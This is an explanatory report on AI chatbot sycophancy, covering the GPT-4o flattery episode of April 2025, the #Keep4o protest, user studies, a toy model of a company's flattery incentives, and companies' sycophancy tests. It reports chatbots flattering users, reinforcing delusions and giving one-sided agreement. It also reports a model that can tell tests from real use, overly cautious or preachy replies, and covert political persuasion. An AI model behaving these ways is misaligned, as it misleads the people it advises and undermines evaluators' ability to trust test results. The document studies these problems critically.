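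### Does noticing protect anyone?

Noticing sycophancy would be most useful if it stopped people from being misled. The closest test is an experiment on warning labels, which alert people to sycophancy they might have missed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, but the banner above the chat varied.

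One group saw no banner. A second read only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These changes are small. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful, would move a person from the middle of a group to about the 56th percentile. Neither warning changed how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared about them.

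The warnings did not reliably change what people thought about their own conflict. Those who saw one were slightly less sure they were in the right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. Their willingness to make amends barely changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive a sycophantic chatbot and how much it influences them. Their figures for certainty about who was right show this less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Certainty fell by 0.09, nearly as much as the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, though only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a drop in certainty of 0.19 or 0.20, which would pass the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, so the warnings may have protected people a little.

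They almost certainly did not protect them much. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, which used the same scale, the approving chatbot made people more certain that they were right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the published margin of error. Even the most favourable estimate for a warning would cancel only about a third of that. (The comparison is rough, because the 0.6 measures the distance from a chatbot that blamed people, not from a balanced one.)

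A banner is also a weak substitute for noticing. Some people probably ignored it, and others may have accepted that chatbots flatter users without believing this one was flattering them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention research on the "third-person effect", in which people believe a bias affects others more than themselves. A person who catches a chatbot praising a plan they know is bad has much more convincing evidence than a banner provides. None of these studies tested whether catching flattery this way protects people better.

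Noticing flattery may not stop it from working. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, *Insincere flattery actually works*, as evidence that flattery still affects people's behaviour after they recognize it as insincere. If flattery from chatbots works the same way, the people who mocked GPT-4o's compliments may still have been influenced by them.

What people do after noticing flattery may matter more than noticing it. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study had learned to skip the compliments. That saves time and irritation, but it does nothing about uncritical agreement in the rest of the answer. Others changed their settings to ask for criticism, with mixed results. One student Bo and colleagues interviewed had told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation and found that "it doesn't work".

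Good habits might help even people who don't notice sycophancy. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots, although these students were no better at recognizing its sycophancy. The researchers had expected that frequent users might have strategies for dealing with it, but the experiment did not identify what they did differently. There were also so few students that the result could be due to chance.

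Reddit users recommended asking questions without revealing the answer they hoped for or feared. One gave the example of someone who feels ill after eating a banana. Asking whether bananas cause allergies, and mentioning the symptoms, invites ChatGPT to confirm the suspicion, whereas asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced reply. This approach doesn't depend on spotting flattery, because it gives the model less to agree with. But the second question leaves out the symptoms, which someone with a real allergy would need to mention.

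## Whose complaints were these, and why did other users later want GPT-4o back?

The people who mocked the April version were not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it, people in the A/B test had liked the update, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both can be true, because an A/B test compares averages. Suppose that among 100 people with the new version, 20 began using ChatGPT one more day a week, while five who had used it three days a week gave it up. Total use would rise by five days a week, which looks like a success, even if the five who left wrote all the angry posts. (These numbers are invented.)

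While the update was still live, Goedecke warned against reading too much into the reaction. Developers on Twitter don't represent most of OpenAI's users, and Goedecke found it at least plausible that the average user loved being validated by ChatGPT, just as people love being validated by each other. On this view, the April version's sycophancy failed, at least with "jaded AI-familiar engineers", because it was too strong to be convincing, and the backlash didn't show that people dislike sycophancy.

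This was a guess, as Goedecke acknowledged, since only OpenAI knew how its users as a whole were responding to the new personality. The woman who told her sibling she was having trouble trusting ChatGPT is slight evidence against it, because she had no technical background. The public heard about her only because her sibling ran what VentureBeat calls a popular X account on AI and politics, so other non-technical users may have felt the same without saying so publicly.

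The "deep" post got 26,000 upvotes, about one for every 19,000 people who used ChatGPT each week. Most users never saw the post, so their silence doesn't show whether they liked the update.

### People with no reason to complain

Users complain publicly about flattery only if they notice it, mind it and take the trouble to post. People who believe the praise, like those who sent Altman admiring emails in March, don't complain because they don't recognize it as flattery.

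The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a version does. A version that convinces a tenth of its users that they are geniuses and irritates the rest will draw far more complaints than one that convinces most of its users.

Sometimes an outsider notices instead, like the friend who posted about the relationship advice in April. But most conversations with a chatbot are private, so nobody else can object.

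People who enjoyed ChatGPT's manner had no reason to post in April. Many of them spoke up in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. They hadn't necessarily liked the April version, or even used it. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025), a reprint from the *New York Times*, describes Markus Schmidt, a 48-year-old composer in Paris who first tried ChatGPT in July, when the default was the March version again. He started by asking it to identify flowers and was soon telling it about traumas from his youth.

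### The protest of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from each ChatGPT account when that account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that there was no notice period. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

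Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that developers found performance had got worse. ChatGPT now chose a model for each question automatically, and other users suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper models. But many posts were about a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human".

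OpenAI reversed its decision in about a day. Around noon California time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said the model would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, while free users still had to use GPT-5. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o.

Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake. In a 10 August post quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, he also gave a reason to be wary of users' attachment to them, writing that if a user was mentally fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that".

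OpenAI almost certainly brought back the March version. Users had pushed it to withdraw one flattering version in April, and in August other users, or perhaps some of the same ones, pushed it to restore another that Altman had called too sycophantic.

### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first days of the protest on X. Lai collected the public English-language posts tagged #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August, a total of 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories from the posts, and recorded which categories each one fitted.

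About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was "a huge blow". Another believed that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. A third wished they had been able to say goodbye.

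Lai also tested whether the anger was partly about having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Language about grief and friendship did not rise in the same way. But 31 posts is a very small sample, and saying "forced" is already close to making a claim about rights.

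The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu, covers more people over a longer period, using 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from 6,270 accounts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to classify them. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a single post could count towards two kinds of reason.

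| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights, including choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a history of working together | 11% |

Flattery isn't on the list, but few people would give it as their reason. Someone who missed being praised would probably say they missed the model's style or had trusted it. The reasons listed also come from committed campaigners, who posted about ten times each on average.

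Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) looked at the reaction more broadly in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, using 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI chatbots, dating from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts about a given chatbot as positive, negative or neutral, and checked its results against three human readers on a sample of 150. They compared equal periods before and after each new model came out.

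After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study. The complaints that grew most were about removed features, forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent behaviour. Some people had lost a companion, and others had lost a way of working they had spent months getting right.

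This makes it hard to treat the August protest as evidence that users wanted flattery. OpenAI changed the model, the menu and how ChatGPT chose between models in a single day, and any of these changes could have annoyed people. The share of negative posts about OpenAI had also been rising for years, from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that people who discuss chatbots on Reddit are probably more technical than most users, so the protest has the same weakness as evidence that Goedecke saw in the April complaints.

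### Did they want to be flattered?

Much of what the protesters asked for is compatible with honesty. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and other long conversations, and pointed out that not everyone needs a model built for coding. A novelist can want a lively writing partner without wanting to hear that every chapter is brilliant. Some of the chatbot replies in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment were warm but did not take the user's side.

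In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. She also thought that some very attached users might grieve for the chatbot as they would for a friend. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, thought that ChatGPT ought to be more careful with questions such as whether to leave a partner, but that people who already rely on it for such advice could suffer if it changes without warning.

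Still, the warm GPT-4o was also more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on the ChatGPT website, where most people use them. Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. In 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, weighted by severity. This included flattering the user, reinforcing delusions, raising the emotional stakes and giving harmful advice. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, though, and seldom pushed back.

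Some researchers think users were wrong about what had changed. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested three OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and loneliness, running each conversation five times per model. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a small model of the newer generation. The newer model was better at recognizing a crisis. Early in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for this, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should be left to a professional.

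The finding about crises matters for anyone who relies on a chatbot for support. The finding about empathy is weaker. An AI judge in a product made by the Keemans' own company did the scoring, and every model scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to show. The Keemans also tested the models through OpenAI's service for developers, where, according to Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o behaved very differently from the version on the website. And a reply can recognize someone's distress but still sound impersonal.

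The protesters may not have been able to separate GPT-4o's warmth from its tendency to agree with them. Lai found them praising it for support without judgement, which could mean that it was kind when they made mistakes or that it never pointed those mistakes out. The fairest way to find out what they missed would be to offer them a chatbot that was as warm as GPT-4o but disagreed more readily, and nobody seems to have done this.

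### OpenAI turns the warmth back up

OpenAI began adjusting GPT-5 a week after its launch, announcing on 15 August that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. Users would see small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said these were "not flattery" and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism noted that the company hadn't explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy.

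Some users objected to this change. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer who was about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in its replies. OpenAI now had a single default personality for customers who disagreed about whether it should be more or less warm.

In September OpenAI found a partial way around the conflict for risky conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had picked. A paying user who confided in GPT-4o could therefore get answers from another model when they most wanted GPT-4o. This became another grievance of the #Keep4o campaign.

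Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and one goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could now be friendlier.

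OpenAI did have some idea of how many people might be at risk. The analysis of psychosis and mania also found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people. That is almost 200 times the number of accounts in Wu's study.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, introduced a model that was "warmer by default". It also increased the choice of personalities to eight, including Professional, Efficient, Friendly, Quirky and Cynical, and announced a trial of separate controls for qualities such as warmth and emoji use. In April, Goedecke had imagined a "friendliness" slider but doubted that it would remove the incentive to flatter.

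One example in the announcement shows how easily warmth becomes approval. A user has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5's reply offers sympathy, says that most people probably didn't, and suggests keeping a spare top in a desk drawer. GPT-5.1's reply begins "no, they didn't", although the model had no information about what the colleagues thought. The reply adds that such moments make the user more likeable and that colleagues probably respected them for carrying on, which it calls "resilience". GPT-5.1's reply may well be kinder, and the stakes are low, but OpenAI had chosen to advertise an answer that was more reassuring and less careful about the facts.

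GPT-5.1 calmed the protest somewhat. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit complaints about removed features and untrustworthiness fell sharply after its release, though they say users became less angry more than they became enthusiastic. Some of the anger would probably have faded anyway in the three months since August.

### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback about warmth and creative work had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder said it could be hundreds of thousands. The figure is a limited measure of users' preferences because GPT-4o was no longer the default and people on free accounts couldn't choose it.

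Users got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, although Altman had promised "plenty". According to The Decoder, he had also promised to keep the model available to paying adults. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman's retirement instead of the model's. During a live podcast that month, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's API, which still offered the model.

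Not everyone at OpenAI shared the users' affection for GPT-4o. In November, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" had called it "an insufficiently aligned model" on X and hoped it would die soon. Roon later deleted the post, but Wu reproduces it.

Many of the February protesters said that GPT-5.2 was cold. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to new safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. In its January announcement, OpenAI had accepted a milder form of the criticism, saying it still had to deal with unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

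OpenAI kept adjusting the tone, and its release notes list four such changes in under eight weeks. On 22 January it rewrote GPT-5.2's default instructions to make the model more conversational, and on 10 February it made the replies "more measured and grounded". GPT-5.3, released on 3 March, used fewer caveats. Two weeks later OpenAI cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI wrote in the notes that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", and that GPT-5.3 was a direct response to users' feedback.

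By then OpenAI had also retired GPT-5.1, the model it had made warmer for these users, after only four months. It has since given longer notice for some models. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90.

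## Does public ridicule make chatbots more honest, or only less obvious?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone many times after April 2025 because users complained about it. People who followed the episode closely disagreed about whether complaints and jokes also make a chatbot more honest.

On the hopeful view, April 2025 was a success of sorts. Users caught the fault almost at once, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update about two days after it reached everyone, and GPT-5 later did much better than GPT-4o in the company's own sycophancy tests. OpenAI wrote in its 2 May account that it cannot predict every problem. For subtle ones, such as changes in tone, it said that "real-world use helps us spot problems", and it expected its tests to lag behind at times. Willison compared the account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails, and thought the new precautions sensible.

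OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Tests of mathematics or chat quality would not have revealed this change in how people used ChatGPT.

Goedecke was sceptical, arguing that users had punished OpenAI for flattering them clumsily. If so, a company can satisfy its critics by flattering them more skilfully. Goedecke called sycophancy the first "dark pattern" in chatbots, meaning a design that tricks people into doing things they would rather not do, such as a subscription that takes a phone call to cancel. Companies had reason to keep it, because flattery brought users back and raised scores on leaderboards such as LM Arena. Flattery could also leave users needing more of it. Someone whom ChatGPT has convinced of their genius might publish an essay, see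 everyone ignore it, and go back to ChatGPT for comfort.

In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Emmett Shear wrote that companies give their models no privacy in which to work out how to be "both honest and polite". If his complaint about A/B tests is right, a company that tones down one personality and then uses the same tests to choose the next will drift back towards flattery, perhaps of a kind that fewer people notice.

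Both sides accept that ridicule got rid of the April version. They disagree about what a company gains from flattery that nobody ridicules.

### A company's best level of flattery

A small calculation shows why that gain matters so much. Suppose a company can set its chatbot's flattery at any level from 0 to 10, and each level adds one point to the value of users coming back. Up to level 6, nobody makes a fuss. Each level above 6 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a scandal, which would cost the company 10 points. The expected cost of a scandal is therefore 2.5 points for every level above 6. (All these numbers are invented.)

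| Level of flattery | Value of users' return | Expected cost of scandal | Net result | Net result with an internal test | Net result if users' liking peaks at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −6 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | −9 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −15 | −12 |

With no risk of scandal, the company would choose level 10 sycophancy. The risk of public ridicule lowers its choice to level 6 but no further, because each level up to 6 still earns it a point.

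Even that much depends on the scandal doing enough damage. At a loss of 4 points, the expected loss per level equals the gain (0.25 × 4 = 1), so if the scandal did any less damage, the company would go all the way to 10. OpenAI has never said how much the April episode hurt it. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown by more than half by the autumn, so the lasting damage can't have been great.

A company that can't control flattery precisely has some reason to leave a margin below the level that causes a scandal. Suppose that training always lands one level above or below the target, with equal probability. Aiming for 6 then earns either 5 or 4.5, an average of 4.75. Aiming for 5 earns either 4 or 6, an average of 5, so the company does better with the lower target. If users learned to recognize milder flattery, scandals would begin at a lower level, which could push the target down further.

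An internal test can do much more. Suppose the company measures flattery before every launch and subtracts 1.5 points from a new version's score for each level of flattery. Each level still earns only one point, so the best choice is 0. But the penalty has to be larger than the gain. If it were 0.9 points per level, the best choice would still be 6, even though the company could truthfully say that it tests for sycophancy.

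In the last column, users' liking rises by one point per level up to level 4, then falls at the same rate. The company stops at level 4 out of self-interest, without a scandal or a test.

The calculation treats flattery as a single quantity, but a real company could cut the gushing praise that people mock and keep the uncritical agreement that they seldom notice.

### How much flattery do users want?

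The best evidence on how much sycophancy users like best comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University. In March 2026 they asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. For example, people had to divide $3 with a stranger, estimate a tax bill, or choose between a savings account and an investment fund. Most of the decisions involved real money.

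Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then chose without talking to a chatbot. For the rest, they spent up to four minutes discussing the choice with one of two chatbots. The researchers instructed both chatbots to have a friendly conversation, and told one to also help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2.

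People liked the more sycophantic conversations slightly less. They rated them 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have brought their chatbots close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation that people like best. That would match the last column of the table.

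This result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's A/B test, in which people came back more often to the version that flattered them more. This may be partly because an A/B test compares whole versions, which can differ in more than flattery. In the experiment, people rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were almost six percentage points more likely to want it again. If the effects of the newer model and of sycophancy add up, people would rate a sycophantic GPT-5.2 roughly 0.1 points more useful than an ordinary GPT-4o. A company that compared only those two would conclude that users preferred the new version, and might never learn that they would have liked it better with less flattery.

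The April version improved in science and mathematics, so something like this may have happened. But OpenAI had tried several other candidates that presumably shared many of those improvements, and users preferred HH.

The setting may matter as well. Someone estimating a tax bill for money wants the right answer, while someone talking about a quarrel may want comfort. Four minutes is also too short to form a habit. Naveed and Fain's results fall in between: their "objective" chatbot came last, and extra sycophancy made no clear difference. Together, the two studies suggest that people like today's ordinary chatbot more than a candid one, but like a more flattering one no more, or slightly less. If so, a company would gain little from adding flattery, but would also have little commercial reason to remove what is already there.

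### Models from eight companies

If ridicule had made chatbots in general more honest, newer models should be less sycophantic than older ones. To check for a trend, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each message described one of the 30 decisions and a leaning in one direction. A language model then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the leaning and how many opposed it.

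All 54 models gave more support than opposition on average. The supporting share has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could easily be due to chance. If it continued at the same rate, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the experiment's deliberately sycophantic chatbots. Ratings of how much the models flattered and agreed with the user also showed no significant trend.

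These results don't fit a simple version of either view. Skilful flattery does not seem to be spreading quickly, and ridicule does not seem to have reduced sycophancy across the industry. But an average of eight could hide a fall at one company, and OpenAI did report a fall in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers also told every model to reply in about two sentences, which left little room for gushing or candour.

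### What sycophancy did to people's decisions

The remaining sycophancy would matter less if people made good decisions despite it, and in the experiment they often did. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% favoured the user's initial leaning, yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher figure ended up about one standard deviation above those who leaned towards a lower one. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth.

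Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a one-sided adviser mentions things people have overlooked, and that people are most likely to overlook reasons against what they already want to do. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Few experts expected choices to move this way. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning.

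Extra sycophancy removed most of this benefit. The supporting share rose to 77%, and the gap between the two groups barely narrowed. People seemed to notice little of the loss. They were surer of their choices after using the more sycophantic chatbot than after using the ordinary one, although their errors had fallen by less (a difference that was not significant in every analysis).

In one study, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how much a chatbot moved people's choices, and flattery was the worst. Users mostly mock the flattery, so a company could remove everything they laugh at and still leave most of the chatbot's effect on their decisions. The researchers did not vary flattery and supporting arguments separately, so this is a correlation, but it agrees with what other experiments found about uncritical agreement.

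People who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the ordinary chatbot much like everyone else. Frequent users moved further from their initial leanings than people who used AI less than once a week, so there was no sign that heavy use made people more susceptible.

Most of these decisions had little to do with the participants' own lives. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or pride is at stake, and they point to Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts.

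### Claude and personal advice

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has measured sycophancy in this kind of conversation. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, users asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader, also a version of Claude, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit.

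The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about relationships and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3%, out of 9%).

The typical failures were subtle. Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story, or help users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. These replies don't look absurd in a screenshot, and they resemble the relationship advice that a Reddit user complained about in April 2025.

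Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. The grader found sycophancy in 18% of those conversations and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships.

Anthropic used these findings in training. Researchers invented relationship problems in which the user criticizes Claude's first assessment or gives many one-sided details. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

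The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. Each new model continued from the middle, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Many things change between models, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from the new training.

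This is close to the internal test in the calculation. Anthropic chose relationships because it had counted more sycophantic conversations there than anywhere else, without waiting for someone to post a screenshot. Its figures depend on a Claude model's judgment of other Claude models, though the researchers checked a few of the verdicts by hand. The figures also can't be compared with OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came from different conversations and a different grader.

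One of Anthropic's examples is almost a repeat of Josh Whiton's IQ question. A user wanted Claude to praise their writing, then asked it to estimate their intelligence from the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer, while a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, replied that it didn't have enough information to judge. People had ridiculed GPT-4o for the same kind of flattery in April 2025, but evidently that didn't stop another company's later model from doing it.

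### What the system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both makes sense, because a company that penalized only flattery might train a model to be needlessly harsh, which is no more honest than flattery.

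The same card reports that Sonnet 5's output mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models' output did, and that its internal workings suggested it could usually tell tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behaviour so far. But if a model were candid only when it recognized a test, a good sycophancy score on any internal test would be weak evidence about the advice it gives to users.

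Overall safety scores are not much help in tracking sycophancy from one model to the next. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on an automated audit. In a later card, Anthropic reported a slight regression on the same audit for Claude Mythos 5.1. These results combine many kinds of misbehaviour, so sycophancy could have risen or fallen in either case.

OpenAI has published less about sycophancy in its recent everyday models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) give no sycophancy score in their safety sections, although the GPT-5 card did a year earlier. OpenAI may well still run the tests it promised after the rollback. But without published results, nobody outside the company can tell whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since GPT-5, or how bad a score would have to be to stop a launch.

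Both cards do cover emotional reliance, a related problem in which a chatbot encourages someone to depend on it. OpenAI tests for this by simulating a user in a long, deliberately difficult conversation and measuring the share of replies that follow its rules. In August, the new GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 96.1% of replies, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two results comparable. A chatbot can flatter people without making them dependent, so this test can't replace a test for sycophancy.

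On a similar test about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, scoring 90.1% against 96.7%. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users. The live trial in April 2025 differed in an important way, since it measured how much people liked the model rather than how often it misbehaved. But in both cases OpenAI had a worrying result from testing and a reassuring one from live use, and released the model.

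### From complaints to tests

The view that public ridicule makes chatbots more honest looks most plausible where a company turns complaints into a permanent test. OpenAI does this for factual accuracy. One of its test sets consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error, and GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on it than GPT-5.5 Instant. Such a test gives the company a reason to reduce even errors that would never cause a scandal.

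Flattery is harder to collect this way because people who believe it don't flag it. Anthropic partly solved this by drawing the conversations in its stress test from users who had pressed either thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since both buttons share the conversation with the company. The researchers then picked out the conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, so a user who was delighted with the flattery could supply a test case without noticing a problem.

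### Flattery that looks like criticism

Companies could pass all these tests and still flatter people, if Goedecke's later post, *Advanced AI sycophancy*, is right. Goedecke suspects that newer models please educated users who dislike open praise by raising objections they can easily answer. These users then feel that they welcome rigorous criticism and that their idea has survived it. A devastating objection would be more useful, but they would enjoy it much less.

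Goedecke's evidence comes from asking models for comments on blog drafts. Sometimes a model would suggest moving the second step of an argument in front of the first. When Goedecke made the change and showed the new draft to a fresh copy of the same model, it would praise the draft and suggest the original order.

That shows the advice was worthless, but not that the model was flattering anyone. A chatbot asked for suggestions may always make one, whoever is asking. A better test would submit the same draft as a nervous beginner, as a confident expert and with no description of the user, then check whether the objections became easier to answer when the user seemed more sensitive.

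The suspicion still matters, because current measures would probably miss this kind of sycophancy. Anthropic's grader checks for willingness to push back, which a chatbot can show with a trivial objection. Conlon and Schwardmann count a feeble reason against the user's leaning the same as a serious one. Goedecke thinks current sycophancy benchmarks are useful, but says they are aimed at the obvious style of GPT-4o.

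One way to catch less obvious sycophancy is to plant errors, as Bo and colleagues did in their students' programs. A tester could hide a serious flaw in a business plan and check whether the chatbot mentions it. A reply that criticized the order of the paragraphs but missed the flaw would fail, however critical it sounded.

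## Which other subtle dispositions could users correct in this way?

Users can push a company into removing a trait from its chatbot only if some of them notice the trait, learn that others see it too, attribute it to something the company can change, and want it gone.

The April version's gushing tone showed in single replies, and within a day users were comparing examples on Reddit and X. They blamed the update, which OpenAI could undo. Not everyone wanted the flattery gone, but the users who did complained loudly enough to get the update rolled back.

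Completing the steps doesn't guarantee a correction. Some users had noticed the March version's flattery, compared notes, traced it to the right update and asked for less of it, but OpenAI kept that version. Still, a trait is unlikely to come under public pressure if users can't complete all the steps.

### A chatbot that quietly argues politics

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert political persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

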